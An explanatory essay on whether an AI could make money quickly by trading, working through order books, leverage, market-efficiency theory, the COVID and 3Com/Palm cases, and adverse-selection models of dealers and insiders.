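# Whether financial trading offers easy returns or punishes gaps in knowledge

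## The claim that an AI could get rich by trading

Much financial trading runs through computers, and some of the most profitable trading firms let statistical rules choose their trades. People who think about advanced AI have therefore long treated trading as a likely source of money for a machine smarter than humans. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, lists "outsmarting financial markets" first among the things such a technology might do, ahead of out-inventing human researchers and out-manipulating human leaders. *The Awakening Marketplace*, an undated essay on machine intelligence, supposes that a superintelligence may want to get rich quickly, and uses as its model the hedge fund manager James Simons, who earned an estimated $2.8 billion in 2007 by using computers to trade.

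Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania who writes about AI, called the financial markets the "easiest way to make money fast" from a superhuman AI, "almost by definition", in a 2026 post that gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026) reproduces. He thought the first laboratory to build one would keep it secret for as long as it could, because trading would make more money than selling other companies access to the model. In September 2024 he had written that traders would be the first people to notice a human-level AI. The two remarks are compatible, since a laboratory that hid its system and traded with it would still leave traces in the prices that traders watch.

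If "superhuman" means better than people at everything, a superhuman AI trades better than people "almost by definition", but it also does everything else better, so trading has no special place among the ways it could make money. In his Bloomberg newsletter *OpenAI Will Own Some Users*, Matt Levine (2025) imagines asking a superintelligent AI how to make money and getting the answer "in all of the ways". It would found a biotech company, an accounting firm, a pest-control company and, certainly, an electronic firm that trades with its own money. Levine adds that the AI would need a human to get it connected to the exchanges, much as it would need humans to kill the bugs. We can infer little from this definition about an AI that is merely quick and widely read, with no specialised knowledge of markets.

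Trading looks like a more generic route to money than drug discovery or pest control. A trader needs a computer, a brokerage account and some cash, but no factory or customers, and can track the results in the account balance. Trading with a small account has also become easier. American rules used to require $25,000 of anyone who frequently bought and sold the same shares within a day in an account that allows borrowing. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA (2026), which supervises American brokers, abolished that minimum from 4 June 2026 and gave brokers until October 2027 to make the change. According to Charles Schwab's *SEC Approves Scrapping $25,000 Day Trader Minimum* (2026), eligible accounts of more than $2,000 can now borrow for trades within the day.

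Sceptics point out that every purchase is also someone else's sale, and the person on the other side may know more. Mistakes lose money, and even expert firms have lost fortunes in days or minutes. A small account also can't grow large quickly without extraordinary returns. Even if $2,000 doubled every year, it would take nine years to pass $1 million.

### How a trade makes or loses money

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of current offers to buy and sell at various prices. The best bid is the highest price a buyer is offering, and the best ask is the lowest price a seller will accept. The gap between them is the bid-ask spread (Optiver, *Bid-Ask spread*). Optiver is a market maker, a firm that keeps offers on both sides of the book and hopes to earn the spread on many trades.

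A trader can add to the order book with a limit order, which sets the worst price she will accept and may never fill, or trade against orders already there with a market order. The American investor guide *Types of Orders* warns that a market order guarantees execution but not the price. In an example from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an investor places a market order for 1,000 shares at $3.00 in a fast-moving market, gets 500 at $3.00 and pays more for the rest.

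A trader has $10,000 and wants to buy a stock with a best bid of $9.98 and a best ask of $10.00, with enough shares quoted at each price to fill her whole order. She sends a market order for 1,000 shares and pays $10,000. If she sold them a second later at the same quotes, she would get back $9,980. The $20 difference, or 0.2%, is what she pays for trading immediately, and she must earn it back before she makes a profit. If both quotes rise by 50 cents after she buys, she can sell at $10.48 and gain $480, but if both fall by 50 cents, she can sell only at $9.48 and loses $520.

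She can also bet that the price will fall by selling short. She borrows 1,000 shares through her broker, sells them at $9.98 and later buys 1,000 shares to return. A 50-cent fall earns her $480 and a 50-cent rise costs her $520, before the fee for borrowing the shares. Unlike the loss on shares she owns, which stops growing if the price reaches zero, her loss on a short sale can keep growing as the price rises.

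Leverage is trading with borrowed money. Suppose she adds $10,000 borrowed from her broker to her own $10,000 and buys 2,000 shares. The same 50-cent rise now brings her $960, and the same fall costs her $1,040. The broker protects its loan by requiring margin, a minimum that her own stake must not drop below. If the minimum is a quarter of the shares' value, she reaches it when the price has fallen by a third, to about $6.67. The shares are then worth $13,333, of which she owes $10,000 and keeps $3,333. The broker makes a margin call, a demand for more collateral. If she cannot pay, the broker sells the shares, and she permanently loses two-thirds of her money, even if the price returns to $10.00 the following week. Someone who had bought 1,000 shares without a loan would by then have lost almost nothing.

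FINRA's new rules say a broker must require customers to cover a shortfall that arises during the day as promptly as possible. A customer who habitually fails to do so, and who leaves a shortfall uncovered past the fifth business day, may not add to her borrowing or her short positions for 90 days or until she has covered it. Large funds face similar pressure from their banks. In July 2026 Situational Awareness, the hedge fund of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, sold its stock holdings to the investment firm Citadel. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the fund had lost money on some big positions and was under pressure from the banks that had lent against its holdings. Share prices jumped after the sale. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, a commentary for the firm Interactive Brokers, found the jump understandable because a forced seller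 had left the market.

Now let a year go by. The trader bought her 1,000 shares without borrowing and sells them at $11.20, a return of 12%. Whether that reflects any skill depends on what the same risks would have earned without it. Suppose that cash paid 4% over the year and that the stock market as a whole returned 10%. Her market exposure, or beta, measures how far her holding tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Her excess return, or alpha, is the remainder after an allowance for that exposure:

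excess return = return − [cash rate + beta × (market return − cash rate)]

With a beta of 1, the allowance is 10% and her excess return is 2%. With a beta of 1.5, the allowance is 4 + 1.5 × 6 = 13%, so her 12% return falls one point short. She made $1,200 in either case, but with the higher beta she would have done better by putting her money and a modest loan into an index fund, which holds the whole market.

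The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the cash rate divided by the volatility, which is the standard deviation of the yearly returns. If she averaged 12% over many years with a volatility of 20%, her Sharpe ratio would be (12 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.4. Borrowing raises her return but not her Sharpe ratio. The table assumes a beta of 1 for the share and a loan at the 4% cash rate.

| | 1,000 shares, no loan | 2,000 shares, $10,000 loan |
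|---|---|---|
| Return on her $10,000 | 12% | 20% |
| Market exposure (beta) | 1 | 2 |
| Excess return (alpha) | 2% | 4% |
| Volatility | 20% | 40% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An index fund with an average return of 10% and a volatility of 16% would have a Sharpe ratio of 0.375, so her choice of share has earned her very little extra return for the risk. If yearly returns follow a bell curve, a trader with a ratio of 0.4 does worse than cash in about one year out of three.

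### Expected gain and the cost of ignorance

Arguments about AI and trading often confuse how much a trader without special knowledge can expect to gain with how much her ignorance costs her. People can wrongly conclude that a trader who cannot beat the market will be ruined by it, or that a trader who will not be ruined may as well try to beat it.

Suppose that $10.00 is a fair price, meaning that nobody can work out from the available information whether the share will do better or worse than other investments of equal risk. A trader who knows nothing about the company then has an expected excess return of zero before costs. If ignorant purchases lost money predictably, anyone could gain predictably by making the opposite trade, and the price would not be fair. Picking bad shares on purpose at fair prices is therefore about as hard as picking good ones.

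What she loses depends on how she trades. If she puts her $10,000 into an index fund with the same 0.2% spread and leaves it there for the year, she earns the market's return and her ignorance costs her almost nothing. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls trading against professional firms "almost always pointless" and predicts that powerful AI will make profitable mispricings even rarer. But it says ordinary investors need to know only that they should diversify and hold for the long term.

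Suppose instead that she buys and sells with her whole account once on each of 250 trading days, and that prices don't change. The spread alone reduces her $10,000 to about $6,060. With leverage, losses grow much faster. Bloomberg's *Fake Trading Is Hard Work* (2025), another of Levine's newsletters, describes a bet popular with risk-loving amateurs, in which a 2% rise doubles the stake and a 2% fall loses all of it. Such a bet takes roughly fifty-fold leverage, at which a 0.2% spread costs 10% of the stake on every round trip. Levine writes that almost all the people who keep making these bets end up losing almost all their money, which makes it very valuable to take the other side.

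These traders all know equally little about what they buy, and none of them can expect an excess return. Yet one ends the year with the market's gain, another has lost about 40% of her money, and the amateur with the fifty-fold bets will probably lose nearly everything. So even in a market without easy gains, ignorance need not lead to heavy losses, as long as the trader diversifies, trades seldom and does not borrow. An AI that wants to get rich quickly from a small account has a reason to concentrate its bets, trade often and borrow. All of this also assumes that prices are fair, which is false when the person on the other side is trading because they know the price is wrong.

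### Four kinds of knowledge gap

A trader can know a great deal about a company and still lack knowledge that decides the result of a trade. The gap can concern the asset, other traders' positions, the trader's own edge or the trader's own systems.

A gap about the asset is a missing fact that affects its value. In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, uploaded its budget report hours early, at a web address that outsiders could guess from the previous one. According to the office's timeline, as reported by Bloomberg, seven internet addresses had made 44 failed requests for the file that morning. The first successful request came at 11:35, from an address that had already tried 32 times, and by 12:07 the file had been downloaded 43 times by 32 addresses. Anyone who sold British government bonds in that half hour may have sold them to somebody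 who had read the forecast, and better reasoning about published data would not have helped the seller.

A trader with a gap about other traders' positions doesn't know who else holds the same assets, how much they have borrowed, or what would force them to sell. In the example, another fund's margin call could cause the fall to $6.67 without any bad news about the company. Even the best-informed firms have this gap. Fortune (2026) reported that Jane Street, a large trading firm, lost roughly $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month in about a decade, as the troubles of Situational Awareness pushed down share prices. The figure comes from one unnamed person.

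A trader's gaps in knowledge can include whether she has an edge and how large it is. An edge is a positive expected profit per trade that comes from knowing or doing something that other traders do not. If she earns an excess return of 2% with a volatility of 20%, it could easily be luck, and she will bet too much if she mistakes it for skill. *Do AIs Make Good Traders?* (2026), by the investment firm Elm Wealth, tested four AI models in a trading game based on real market days from the past 15 years. The firm told each model to play as a wealthy, middle-aged investor with all of their financial wealth at stake. Google's Gemini bet an average of almost 12 times its bankroll on stocks, for a mean daily return of 1% with a standard deviation of 38.5%. Elm Wealth concluded that the AIs "took way too much risk".

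A trader has a gap in knowledge about her own systems when her programs are not doing what she believes they are doing. Suppose her software fails to record the purchase of 1,000 shares and sends the order again. If her account allows borrowing, she now holds 2,000 shares and owes $10,000, while her screen shows 1,000 shares and no debt. Every later decision starts from the wrong position, and a program can repeat the mistake many times before anyone looks. Even a perfect forecast of the share price would not protect her from this. In 2012, faulty software cost the American trading firm Knight Capital a fortune in under an hour.

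## What market efficiency says, and about whom

An uninformed buyer loses little by paying a fair price. Economists call a market with fair prices efficient, but they have given the word several meanings, which lead to different conclusions about how much a clever newcomer could earn.

### Prices that reflect information

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, conceded that nobody could test so general a phrase, and turned it into a claim about profits. Choose a body of information, such as all past prices. Use it to work out the return a share should earn on average, given its risk. In an efficient market the excess return averages zero, whatever the information happens to be:

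E[return − fair expected return | information] = 0

Fama called this a "fair game". A trading system is a rule for using the information to choose how much money to put into each share. If every share has an expected excess return of zero, so does every combination of shares, and no rule that uses only this information has an expected return above the fair return.

Fama (1970) sorted the evidence on market efficiency by the kind of information that prices reflect. The weak form of the hypothesis concerns past prices. If it holds, a trader gains nothing by buying a share just because it has risen for five days in a row. The semi-strong form covers all public information, so a share's price already reflects the company's published accounts. The strong form extends to information that only some people have. Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and limited evidence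 against the strong form, though he did not expect the full hypothesis to be literally true. In a sequel, Fama (1991) accepted that company insiders know things that prices do not fully reflect.

The economist Burton Malkiel, quoted in lecture slides by Franzoni (2026), calls a market efficient with respect to some information if revealing it to everyone would leave prices unchanged. By this definition, the British bond market of November 2025 could be efficient with respect to every public fact but not with respect to the budget forecast that leaked.

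Market efficiency means that trading is a fair game, which is a claim only about average returns. People often confuse it with the random walk, which Fama treats as a separate and stronger claim that the whole spread of possible returns stays the same whatever has happened. A market can be efficient even if everyone knows that a share price will move sharply on the day a court rules on the company's main patent, as long as nobody can profit on average by guessing the direction.

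Prices could reflect all information only if research and trading were free, so Fama called the extreme version of the hypothesis "surely false" in his 1991 review. He thought Michael Jensen's 1978 version made more economic sense. In that version, prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on it no longer exceeds the cost. A price in an efficient market can therefore be slightly wrong, as long as nobody could profit from correcting it.

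*Accounting for the Anomaly Zoo* (2019) shows how much costs can matter. An anomaly is a pattern in past returns that seems to predict which shares will do better than their risk warrants. To trade on one, an investor buys the shares it favours and sells short the others. After researchers had published these anomalies, the strategies still earned 0.30% a month before costs. But the average bid-ask spread on the shares was about 1%, and the strategies replaced about 15% of each side of the portfolio every month:

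0.30% − 2 × 0.15 × 1% = 0

The pattern is real, but an investor who reads about it and trades on it earns nothing. This market is efficient by Jensen's definition, though it may not be by Fama's 1970 definition.

Some evidence that past returns predict future ones does not show that traders could have profited. Fama's 1991 review reports a study of weekly returns on the New York Stock Exchange from 1962 to 1985. For the largest tenth of companies, the correlation between one week's return and the next was 0.09, so last week's return accounted for less than 1% of the variation in this week's. For the smallest 40% of companies, the correlation was around 0.3. But part of that came from small shares that had not traded recently, so their recorded prices were out of date and traders could not have bought at them.

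### Why nobody can test efficiency alone

All these tests need a fair expected return, which must be estimated. The trader who earned 12% beat the fair return if her share had a beta of 1, but not if it had a beta of 1.5. Beta reflects only one theory of which risks investors get paid for taking. If another risk matters too, the fair return changes again.

Every test of market efficiency also tests the tester's model of fair returns, so a failed test may mean that the market is inefficient or that the model is wrong. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem. Fama concluded that because of it, measuring precisely how efficient a market is would probably remain impossible.

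Summers (1986) observed that economists tended to blame awkward findings on the model of returns rather than on the hypothesis that markets are efficient. He also pointed out that speculators have the same difficulty as economists. A trader who finds shares that seem to earn too much can't easily tell whether the price is wrong or she is being paid for a risk that has not yet materialised. Speculators therefore will not reliably correct pricing mistakes, so prices could stay wrong for a long time.

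The choice of risk model matters least over short periods, because a fair return of 10% a year is only about 0.04% a day. If a share jumps 8% within minutes of a takeover bid and then stays there, the price adjusted quickly under any plausible model of risk. Fama considers studies of such events the most direct evidence on efficiency and finds that they mostly support it.

Returns over several years are much harder to interpret. Fama and Kenneth French found that from 1926 to 1985, periods of three to five years with high returns on New York stocks tended to precede periods with low returns, with correlations of about −0.25 to −0.4. Investors who got carried away and later calmed down would produce this pattern, but so would sensible investors who demanded higher returns at some times than at others. The pattern also vanished when Fama and French left out 1926 to 1940.

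### Why some reward for research must remain

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, asked who would gather information if prices already contained all of it. In their model, a risky asset's return is u = θ + ε. Any trader can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who pay base their orders on θ and the price. The others see only the price, but they know from experience how prices relate to later returns. When θ is high, informed traders buy and push up the price, so a high price suggests good news. It is an imperfect sign because the asset's supply also varies randomly, and a small supply raises the price too.

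Each trader then decides whether learning θ is worth c. The more traders pay, the more closely the price follows θ, and the less an informed trader gains over someone who merely watches the price. The informed also have fewer uninformed traders to profit from. Traders keep switching until both groups do equally well after the cost. In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solve exactly, this happens when

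Var(u | price) ÷ Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac)

where a measures how strongly traders dislike risk. The left side compares how uncertain the return is to someone who sees only the price with how uncertain it is to someone who knows θ. If a × c is 0.05, the ratio is about 1.105, so the uninformed face about 10% more variance. The cheaper the information, the closer the ratio gets to 1, and the less anyone misses by not buying it.

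The amount of random variation in supply doesn't appear in the formula. More random variation makes θ harder to infer from the price, so knowing θ is worth more. Just enough additional traders then pay to learn θ to make the price as informative as before.

If supply doesn't vary, the price reveals θ exactly, so each informed trader could stop paying c and do just as well. But when all of them stop, the price reveals nothing, and as long as c is not too high, someone can profit by learning θ again, so the market has no equilibrium. If information is costly, then, prices can reflect it only in part, and those who gather it must earn something for doing so. Grossman and Stiglitz call this "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

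After paying c, however, the informed are no better off than the uninformed. *Market Efficiency*, a textbook chapter, concludes that in an efficient market the benefits of research would at best cover its costs. This depends on everyone facing the same costs. A trader who could learn θ for half of what others pay would keep the difference, and she might do so by using an AI that reads company filings quickly and cheaply. If all her competitors could rent the same AI, c would fall for everyone and the price would become more informative, which would remove most of her advantage.

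Most investors who want research pay a fund to do it. Gârleanu and Pedersen (2018), in *Efficiently Inefficient Markets for Assets and Asset Management*, add fund managers to the model. Some managers pay for information and others only collect fees, and investors must spend money to find out which are which. In the resulting "efficiently inefficient" market, prices are wrong enough to make research worthwhile for some managers, and informed managers beat the market after fees by enough to cover investors' search costs.

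Markets can reward research, but only large investors gain much from paying to find an informed manager. Suppose vetting a manager costs $20,000 and an informed manager adds 1% a year after fees. In the first year, the manager would add $100,000 for an investor with $10 million but only $100 for one with $10,000. Gârleanu and Pedersen conclude that small investors should remain uninformed.

### Where excess returns come from

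In *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, William Sharpe (1991) showed that traders cannot all beat the market, whether or not prices are fair. He divided investors into passive ones, who hold every share in proportion to its market value, and active ones, who hold anything else. Passive investors earn the market's return before costs. Since the two groups together own the whole market, the average active dollar must also earn the market's return before costs. After costs it earns less than the average passive dollar, because active investors have higher costs.

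Suppose the market is worth $100 billion and returns 10%. Passive investors own $40 billion of it and pay 0.1% a year in costs, while active investors own $60 billion and pay 1%. One active firm with $10 billion is very skilled and earns 15% before costs.

| | Holding | Gain before costs | Return before costs | Return after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive investors | $40 billion | $4.0 billion | 10% | 9.9% |
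| All active investors | $60 billion | $6.0 billion | 10% | 9% |
| – the skilled firm | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | 15% | 14% |
| – the other active investors | $50 billion | $4.5 billion | 9% | 8% |

The skilled firm's extra $500 million comes out of the other active investors' returns. A newcomer who expects to beat the market should therefore be able to say who will lag it and why they will accept lower returns. Some funds do beat the market for many years, which is consistent with Sharpe's arithmetic as long as other active investors do worse.

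The argument assumes that passive investors never need to trade. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, points out that they do, because companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and the indexes that passive funds follow add and drop companies. If a company sells new shares to active funds at $9.50 and index funds buy them at $10.50 when the company joins the index, the active funds gain $1 a share, partly from the company and partly from the index funds. Active investors as a group can therefore earn more than the market, and Pedersen argues that they can be worth their fees in aggregate because they help steer money to the right companies. CFA Institute's *From Sharpe to Pedersen* (2025) takes this to mean that active management isn't zero-sum. The gain does little for newcomers with small accounts, because they are rarely among the first buyers of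 new shares.

### How a fair price protects the ignorant

A trader who picks shares at random, with each company's chance in proportion to its market value, is in effect drawing dollars at random from the whole market. By Sharpe's arithmetic, she can therefore expect the market's return before costs, even if many prices are badly wrong.

People who know little about shares seldom choose them at random. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of superhuman AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he liked playing Super Mario Bros. The people who sell to him have also heard of Super Mario, so his reason won't make him rich. But it won't cost him much either, if the price is fair. Professional investors have studied Nintendo and traded its shares until neither buying nor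 selling was a bargain, so he benefits from their research without paying for it.

The protection concerns averages, so the uncle still bears a lot of risk by holding a single share. Suppose that the market has a volatility of 16%, that each share has a volatility of 40%, and that the movements that shares don't have in common with the market are independent of one another. A portfolio of 30 shares chosen by lot, in equal amounts, has the following volatility:

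√(16² + (40² − 16²) ÷ 30) ≈ 17.3%

An uninformed trader's diversified portfolio of shares has about the same expected return as the market, and in about two years out of three its actual return will be within seven points of the market's. If she invests a small sum, holds the shares for a year and doesn't borrow, her ignorance costs her little more than a single spread, as it would with an index fund. Large orders move prices against the person who places them, and frequent trading would give people who know more than she does more chances to trade with her.

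An AI that knew nothing about finance could do as well as this, but it would not get rich quickly. At 10% a year, $2,000 takes about 65 years to grow to $1 million.

### Efficient relative to whom

Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to call prices "inexploitable" rather than "efficient", because "efficient" leads people to argue about whether markets are wise and just. They treat efficiency as a relation between two parties. Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob, in some domain, if Bob can't predict any of the ways in which her estimates are wrong. For example, if very advanced aliens estimated the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, their figure would be off, but we couldn't say whether it was too high or too low. Most economists think the same of the prices of heavily traded shares, which may be wrong, but not in ways we can predict.

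On this definition, a market can be efficient relative to one trader and not to another. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with chess, where Magnus Carlsen's moves are efficient relative to nearly all human players but not relative to the chess program Stockfish. Fama allowed for this in 1970, when he wrote that disagreement among investors is no sign of inefficiency unless some of them can consistently evaluate the available information better than market prices reflect it. So decades of evidence that fund managers struggle to beat the market don't show that a superhuman reasoner couldn't.

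The inference is valid, but we cannot conclude from it how much the superhuman reasoner would earn. Better reasoning is all Stockfish needs because both chess players see the whole board, whereas a trader lacks some of the relevant facts. If a company books sales too early, a careful reader may be able to discover this from the public footnotes to its accounts, and a superhuman reader would probably find many such things that people miss. But last week's sales are recorded on the company's own computers. A clever reader can estimate them, perhaps by buying data on card payments, while an employee can look up the exact figures, though trading on such knowledge is often illegal. Nobody yet knows whether the factory will burn down next month, and that uncertainty belongs to the ε of Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

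It is an open question how much of the movement in share prices better inference could predict. One estimate in Fama's 1991 review suggests that short-lived pricing mistakes are small. Kenneth French and Richard Roll estimated that no more than 12% of daily price variation later reverses for the average share on the New York Stock Exchange, or about 4% after correcting for the bid-ask spread. This gives a rough idea of how much a trader could gain by spotting errors that disappear within months, but little idea of how much news a better reasoner could have foreseen.

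Prices could also contain large mistakes that disappear slowly. In models by Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers, prices drift far from what shares are worth and return over years. Even a trader who saw these mistakes perfectly might earn little. Suppose a share is worth $10 and costs $11, and on average 0.2% of the gap closes each day. The expected fall is about 0.02% a day, while ordinary daily movements are more than 1%, so the mistake would be hard to detect in price records. A trader who knew the true value could sell the share short. Over a year the gap would shrink to about 61 cents, and she would earn 3.6% before the fee for borrowing the shares. If the share's volatility is 20%, her Sharpe ratio would be about 0.2, roughly half that of an index fund. To do better, she would need to find many such shares whose prices move independently.

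Her own trades would also use up the opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares note that anyone who trades on a piece of knowledge moves the price towards the correct value, so each piece of knowledge is worth only a limited amount of money. The argument about superhuman reasoners doesn't apply to an AI that is only as good as the best human analysts, because such an AI has to beat a price that those analysts and their computers have already helped to set.

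### The COVID trades of 2020

Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that some of their friends made good money by predicting the effect of COVID lockdowns on the stock market before others did. China sealed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, still reached a record on 19 February, then fell by about a third by 23 March. The facts about the virus were public in February, and the friends apparently needed only to reason about them better than other investors. Users of the forum LessWrong debated market efficiency that year in essays such as *Anti-EMH Evidence* and *The EMH Aten't Dead*.

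These trades are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose there was really a 10% chance on 19 February of lockdowns that would cut share prices by a third. A fair price would then have been about 3% lower than without the virus. Someone who bet on a crash at those odds could expect no profit on average, but would have made a lot of money when the crash came. One success therefore can't show whether investors had underestimated the chance of a crash. People who lost money betting on a crash during earlier epidemics are also less likely to talk about it.

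Still, the record high in February is hard to reconcile with the semi-strong form. A growing chance of lockdowns should have pushed prices down, unless good news elsewhere offset it. Judging that chance meant thinking through exponential growth and how governments would respond, which few fund managers had needed to do before. It seems quite likely that some careful outsiders understood the risk better than prices reflected. That fits the milder claim in the same footnote, that nobody can beat the market "in most stocks most of the time". It gives an AI some reason to hope for profits from rare, unfamiliar events, but little reason to expect a steady income. Timing also mattered. The S&P 500 was back at a record by August, so someone who had sold in February and stayed out would have gained nothing by then.

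### 3Com and Palm

On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, its subsidiary that made handheld computers, to the public and some partner firms. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so each 3Com share, which closed at $81.81, came with a claim to Palm shares worth more than $140. These prices implied that the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with plenty of cash, was worth about minus $60 a share. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler examined this case and several like it in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003).

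The joint hypothesis problem doesn't arise here. A 3Com share included a claim on Palm shares, and the rest of 3Com couldn't be worth less than zero to shareholders, because they weren't liable for its debts. No theory of risk could therefore justify the difference in price. Newspapers reported the discrepancy the next day, so prices failed to reflect public information, and the semi-strong form was false for these two shares.

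A trader could in principle buy one 3Com share for $82 and sell 1.5 Palm shares short for about $143. When 3Com handed out its Palm shares, she would use them to repay the ones she had borrowed, keeping about $61 and the rest of 3Com. But she had to borrow Palm shares to do this, and so few were in circulation that most people couldn't get any. Those who could paid high fees, and the lender could ask for the shares back at any time. If Palm rose further before the handover, she would face a margin call. The handover also depended on a ruling from the tax authorities. The price gap closed within a few months, and the few who had managed to borrow shares cheaply did well.

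The market was close to efficient by Jensen's definition, since most traders could not have made a profit after costs. It was inefficient by the definition that Yudkowsky and Soares give, because simple multiplication showed which way the prices were wrong. The prices were predictable and still hard to exploit, so "inexploitable" and "epistemically efficient" do not mean the same thing. Even a superhuman reasoner would have needed a broker with Palm shares to lend in order to profit from the mistake.

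People who bought Palm at $95 could have got the same shares for less by buying 3Com, but most of them presumably never checked. With most shares, not checking would have cost them little, because people who notice an inflated price sell until it falls. That protection failed with Palm because the people who noticed could not find enough shares to borrow and sell.

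## The cost of trading against people who know more

A buyer who knows nothing about a share can safely pay a fair price for it, but she can't choose who sells to her. Suppose she places a limit order to buy at $10.00 and leaves it there. If bad news is about to push the share down to $9.00, anyone who has heard it will sell to her. If the news is good, they will keep their shares, or buy the shares she wanted. Her order is therefore most likely to fill when she would be better off without the shares. Economists call this adverse selection.

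### How a dealer copes with better-informed customers

Economists used to explain the bid-ask spread mainly by the dealer's costs. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that adverse selection creates a spread even if the dealer has no costs. In their model, competition drives the dealer's expected profit on every trade to zero. Customers arrive one at a time, and each may buy one share at the ask, sell one at the bid or leave. Some customers know what the share is worth. The others trade for personal reasons, such as retirement or job loss, and the dealer can't tell the two groups apart.

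Suppose that the share is worth either $90 or $110, with equal chance, and that 20% of customers know which. The other 80% are equally likely to buy or sell, whatever the quotes. Without informed customers, the dealer could buy and sell at $100. With them, he needs an ask price A above $100. An informed customer buys only if the share is worth $110, which costs the dealer 110 − A. An uninformed customer who buys gains him A − 100 on average. He breaks even if

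0.2 × 0.5 × (110 − A) = 0.8 × 0.5 × (A − 100)

which gives A = 102. The same reasoning gives a bid of $98.

A dealer who underestimates how many customers are informed might quote $99 and $101 instead. The table shows what he can expect from 100 customers at each pair of quotes.

| | Quotes of $99 and $101 | Quotes of $98 and $102 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 uninformed customers | +$80 | +$160 |
| 20 informed customers | −$180 | −$160 |
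| Total | −$100 | $0 |

With the narrower spread, he earns $1 from each uninformed customer and loses $9 to each informed one, an average loss of $1 per trade. He also wins all the business, because his prices are the best.

The break-even ask is the average value of the share given that a customer has just chosen to buy it. If the share is worth $110, all the informed customers and half of the others buy, which is 60% of the total. If it is worth $90, only half of the uninformed customers buy, which is 40%. A purchase therefore raises the chance that the share is worth $110 from 50% to 60%, and its average value becomes 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90 = $102. At an ask of $102, the dealer doesn't regret the sale after seeing the customer buy.

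He now starts from a 60% chance of $110, and the same calculation gives a bid of $100 and an ask of about $103.85 for the next customer. If customers buy more often than they sell, the quotes move towards $110 without any announcement. Someone who knows only public information can't predict the next price change, so this market is efficient in Fama's semi-strong sense, but an informed customer still gains $8 on the first trade.

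The 80 uninformed customers lose an average of $2 each, or $160 in total, which is what the 20 informed customers gain. The idea predates the model. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes a 1971 statement that a market maker can survive only if he gains more from customers who need to trade than he loses to informed customers.

In this example the ask is $100 plus $10 times the informed share of customers, so doubling that share from 10% to 20% widens the spread from $2 to $4. A larger informed share also makes prices more informative. Glosten and Milgrom calculated that when the share is small, doubling it means the price reflects nearly everything informed customers know after about a quarter as many trades.

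Trading can stop when too many customers are informed. Suppose uninformed buyers will pay at most $103. If 40% of customers are informed, the dealer has to ask $104, so the uninformed stop buying. Only people who know that the share is worth $110 still want it, and the dealer would lose money selling to them at any price below $110. The information then stays out of the price, because nobody trades on it.

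### Being informed can mean being clever or quick

Glosten and Milgrom call informed customers insiders, but note that they may just be people who are particularly good at processing public information. In this sense, an AI that understood company accounts better than the dealers did would be an insider even without private information, but one that read them only as well as everyone else's software would be among the uninformed 80%.

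Some traders are informed only because they are faster. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes what happens to limit orders when public news arrives. Suppose a trader is bidding $9.98 for a share when news makes it worth $9.50. Everyone will know this a second later, but the fastest firm can sell to her at $9.98 before she cancels. Budish and co-authors argued in 2015 that such chances occur all day, because the prices of closely related assets don't move in exactly the same microsecond. Aquilina and co-authors found these races to trade first in the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include the orders that arrived too late. The races lasted microseconds and made up a substantial share of trading volume.

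A newcomer who hopes to earn the spread with limit orders instead of paying it with market orders takes over the dealer's job, including his exposure to informed customers. If she offers better prices than professional dealers do, she may be in the position of the dealer who quotes $99 and $101. If she offers the same prices, she still loses to anyone who reacts to news faster. A large language model that needs several seconds to write an answer is too slow to compete in these races, which last microseconds.

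### Price impact measures suspicion

Customers in the dealer model trade one share each, so the dealer learns only whether they want to buy or sell. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, let them choose how much. One insider knows what an asset is worth. "Noise traders" place random orders that have nothing to do with its value. Market makers see only the total, and set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that total. Kyle found that

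price change per share ordered = ½ × (standard deviation of the asset's value ÷ standard deviation of noise traders' orders)

Suppose an asset's value averages $100 with a standard deviation of $10, and noise traders' total order averages zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Each share ordered then moves the price by half a cent. If the insider knows that the asset is worth $110, his best choice is to buy 1,000 shares. He expects to pay $105 a share and earn $5 on each, or $5,000 in total. If he bought 2,000, he would expect to push the price to $110 and earn nothing.

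The price impact depends on how much of the total order the market makers attribute to someone who knows more than they do. If no one could have private information, no order would move the price. Here the insider and the noise traders contribute equally to the variation in total orders, so market makers are quite suspicious of every order. An uninformed trader who buys 1,000 shares looks just like the insider to them. She too can expect to pay $105 per share for an asset worth $100 on average, and so to lose $5,000. With 100 shares she would expect to lose only $50, because both the number of shares and the extra price per share are ten times smaller.

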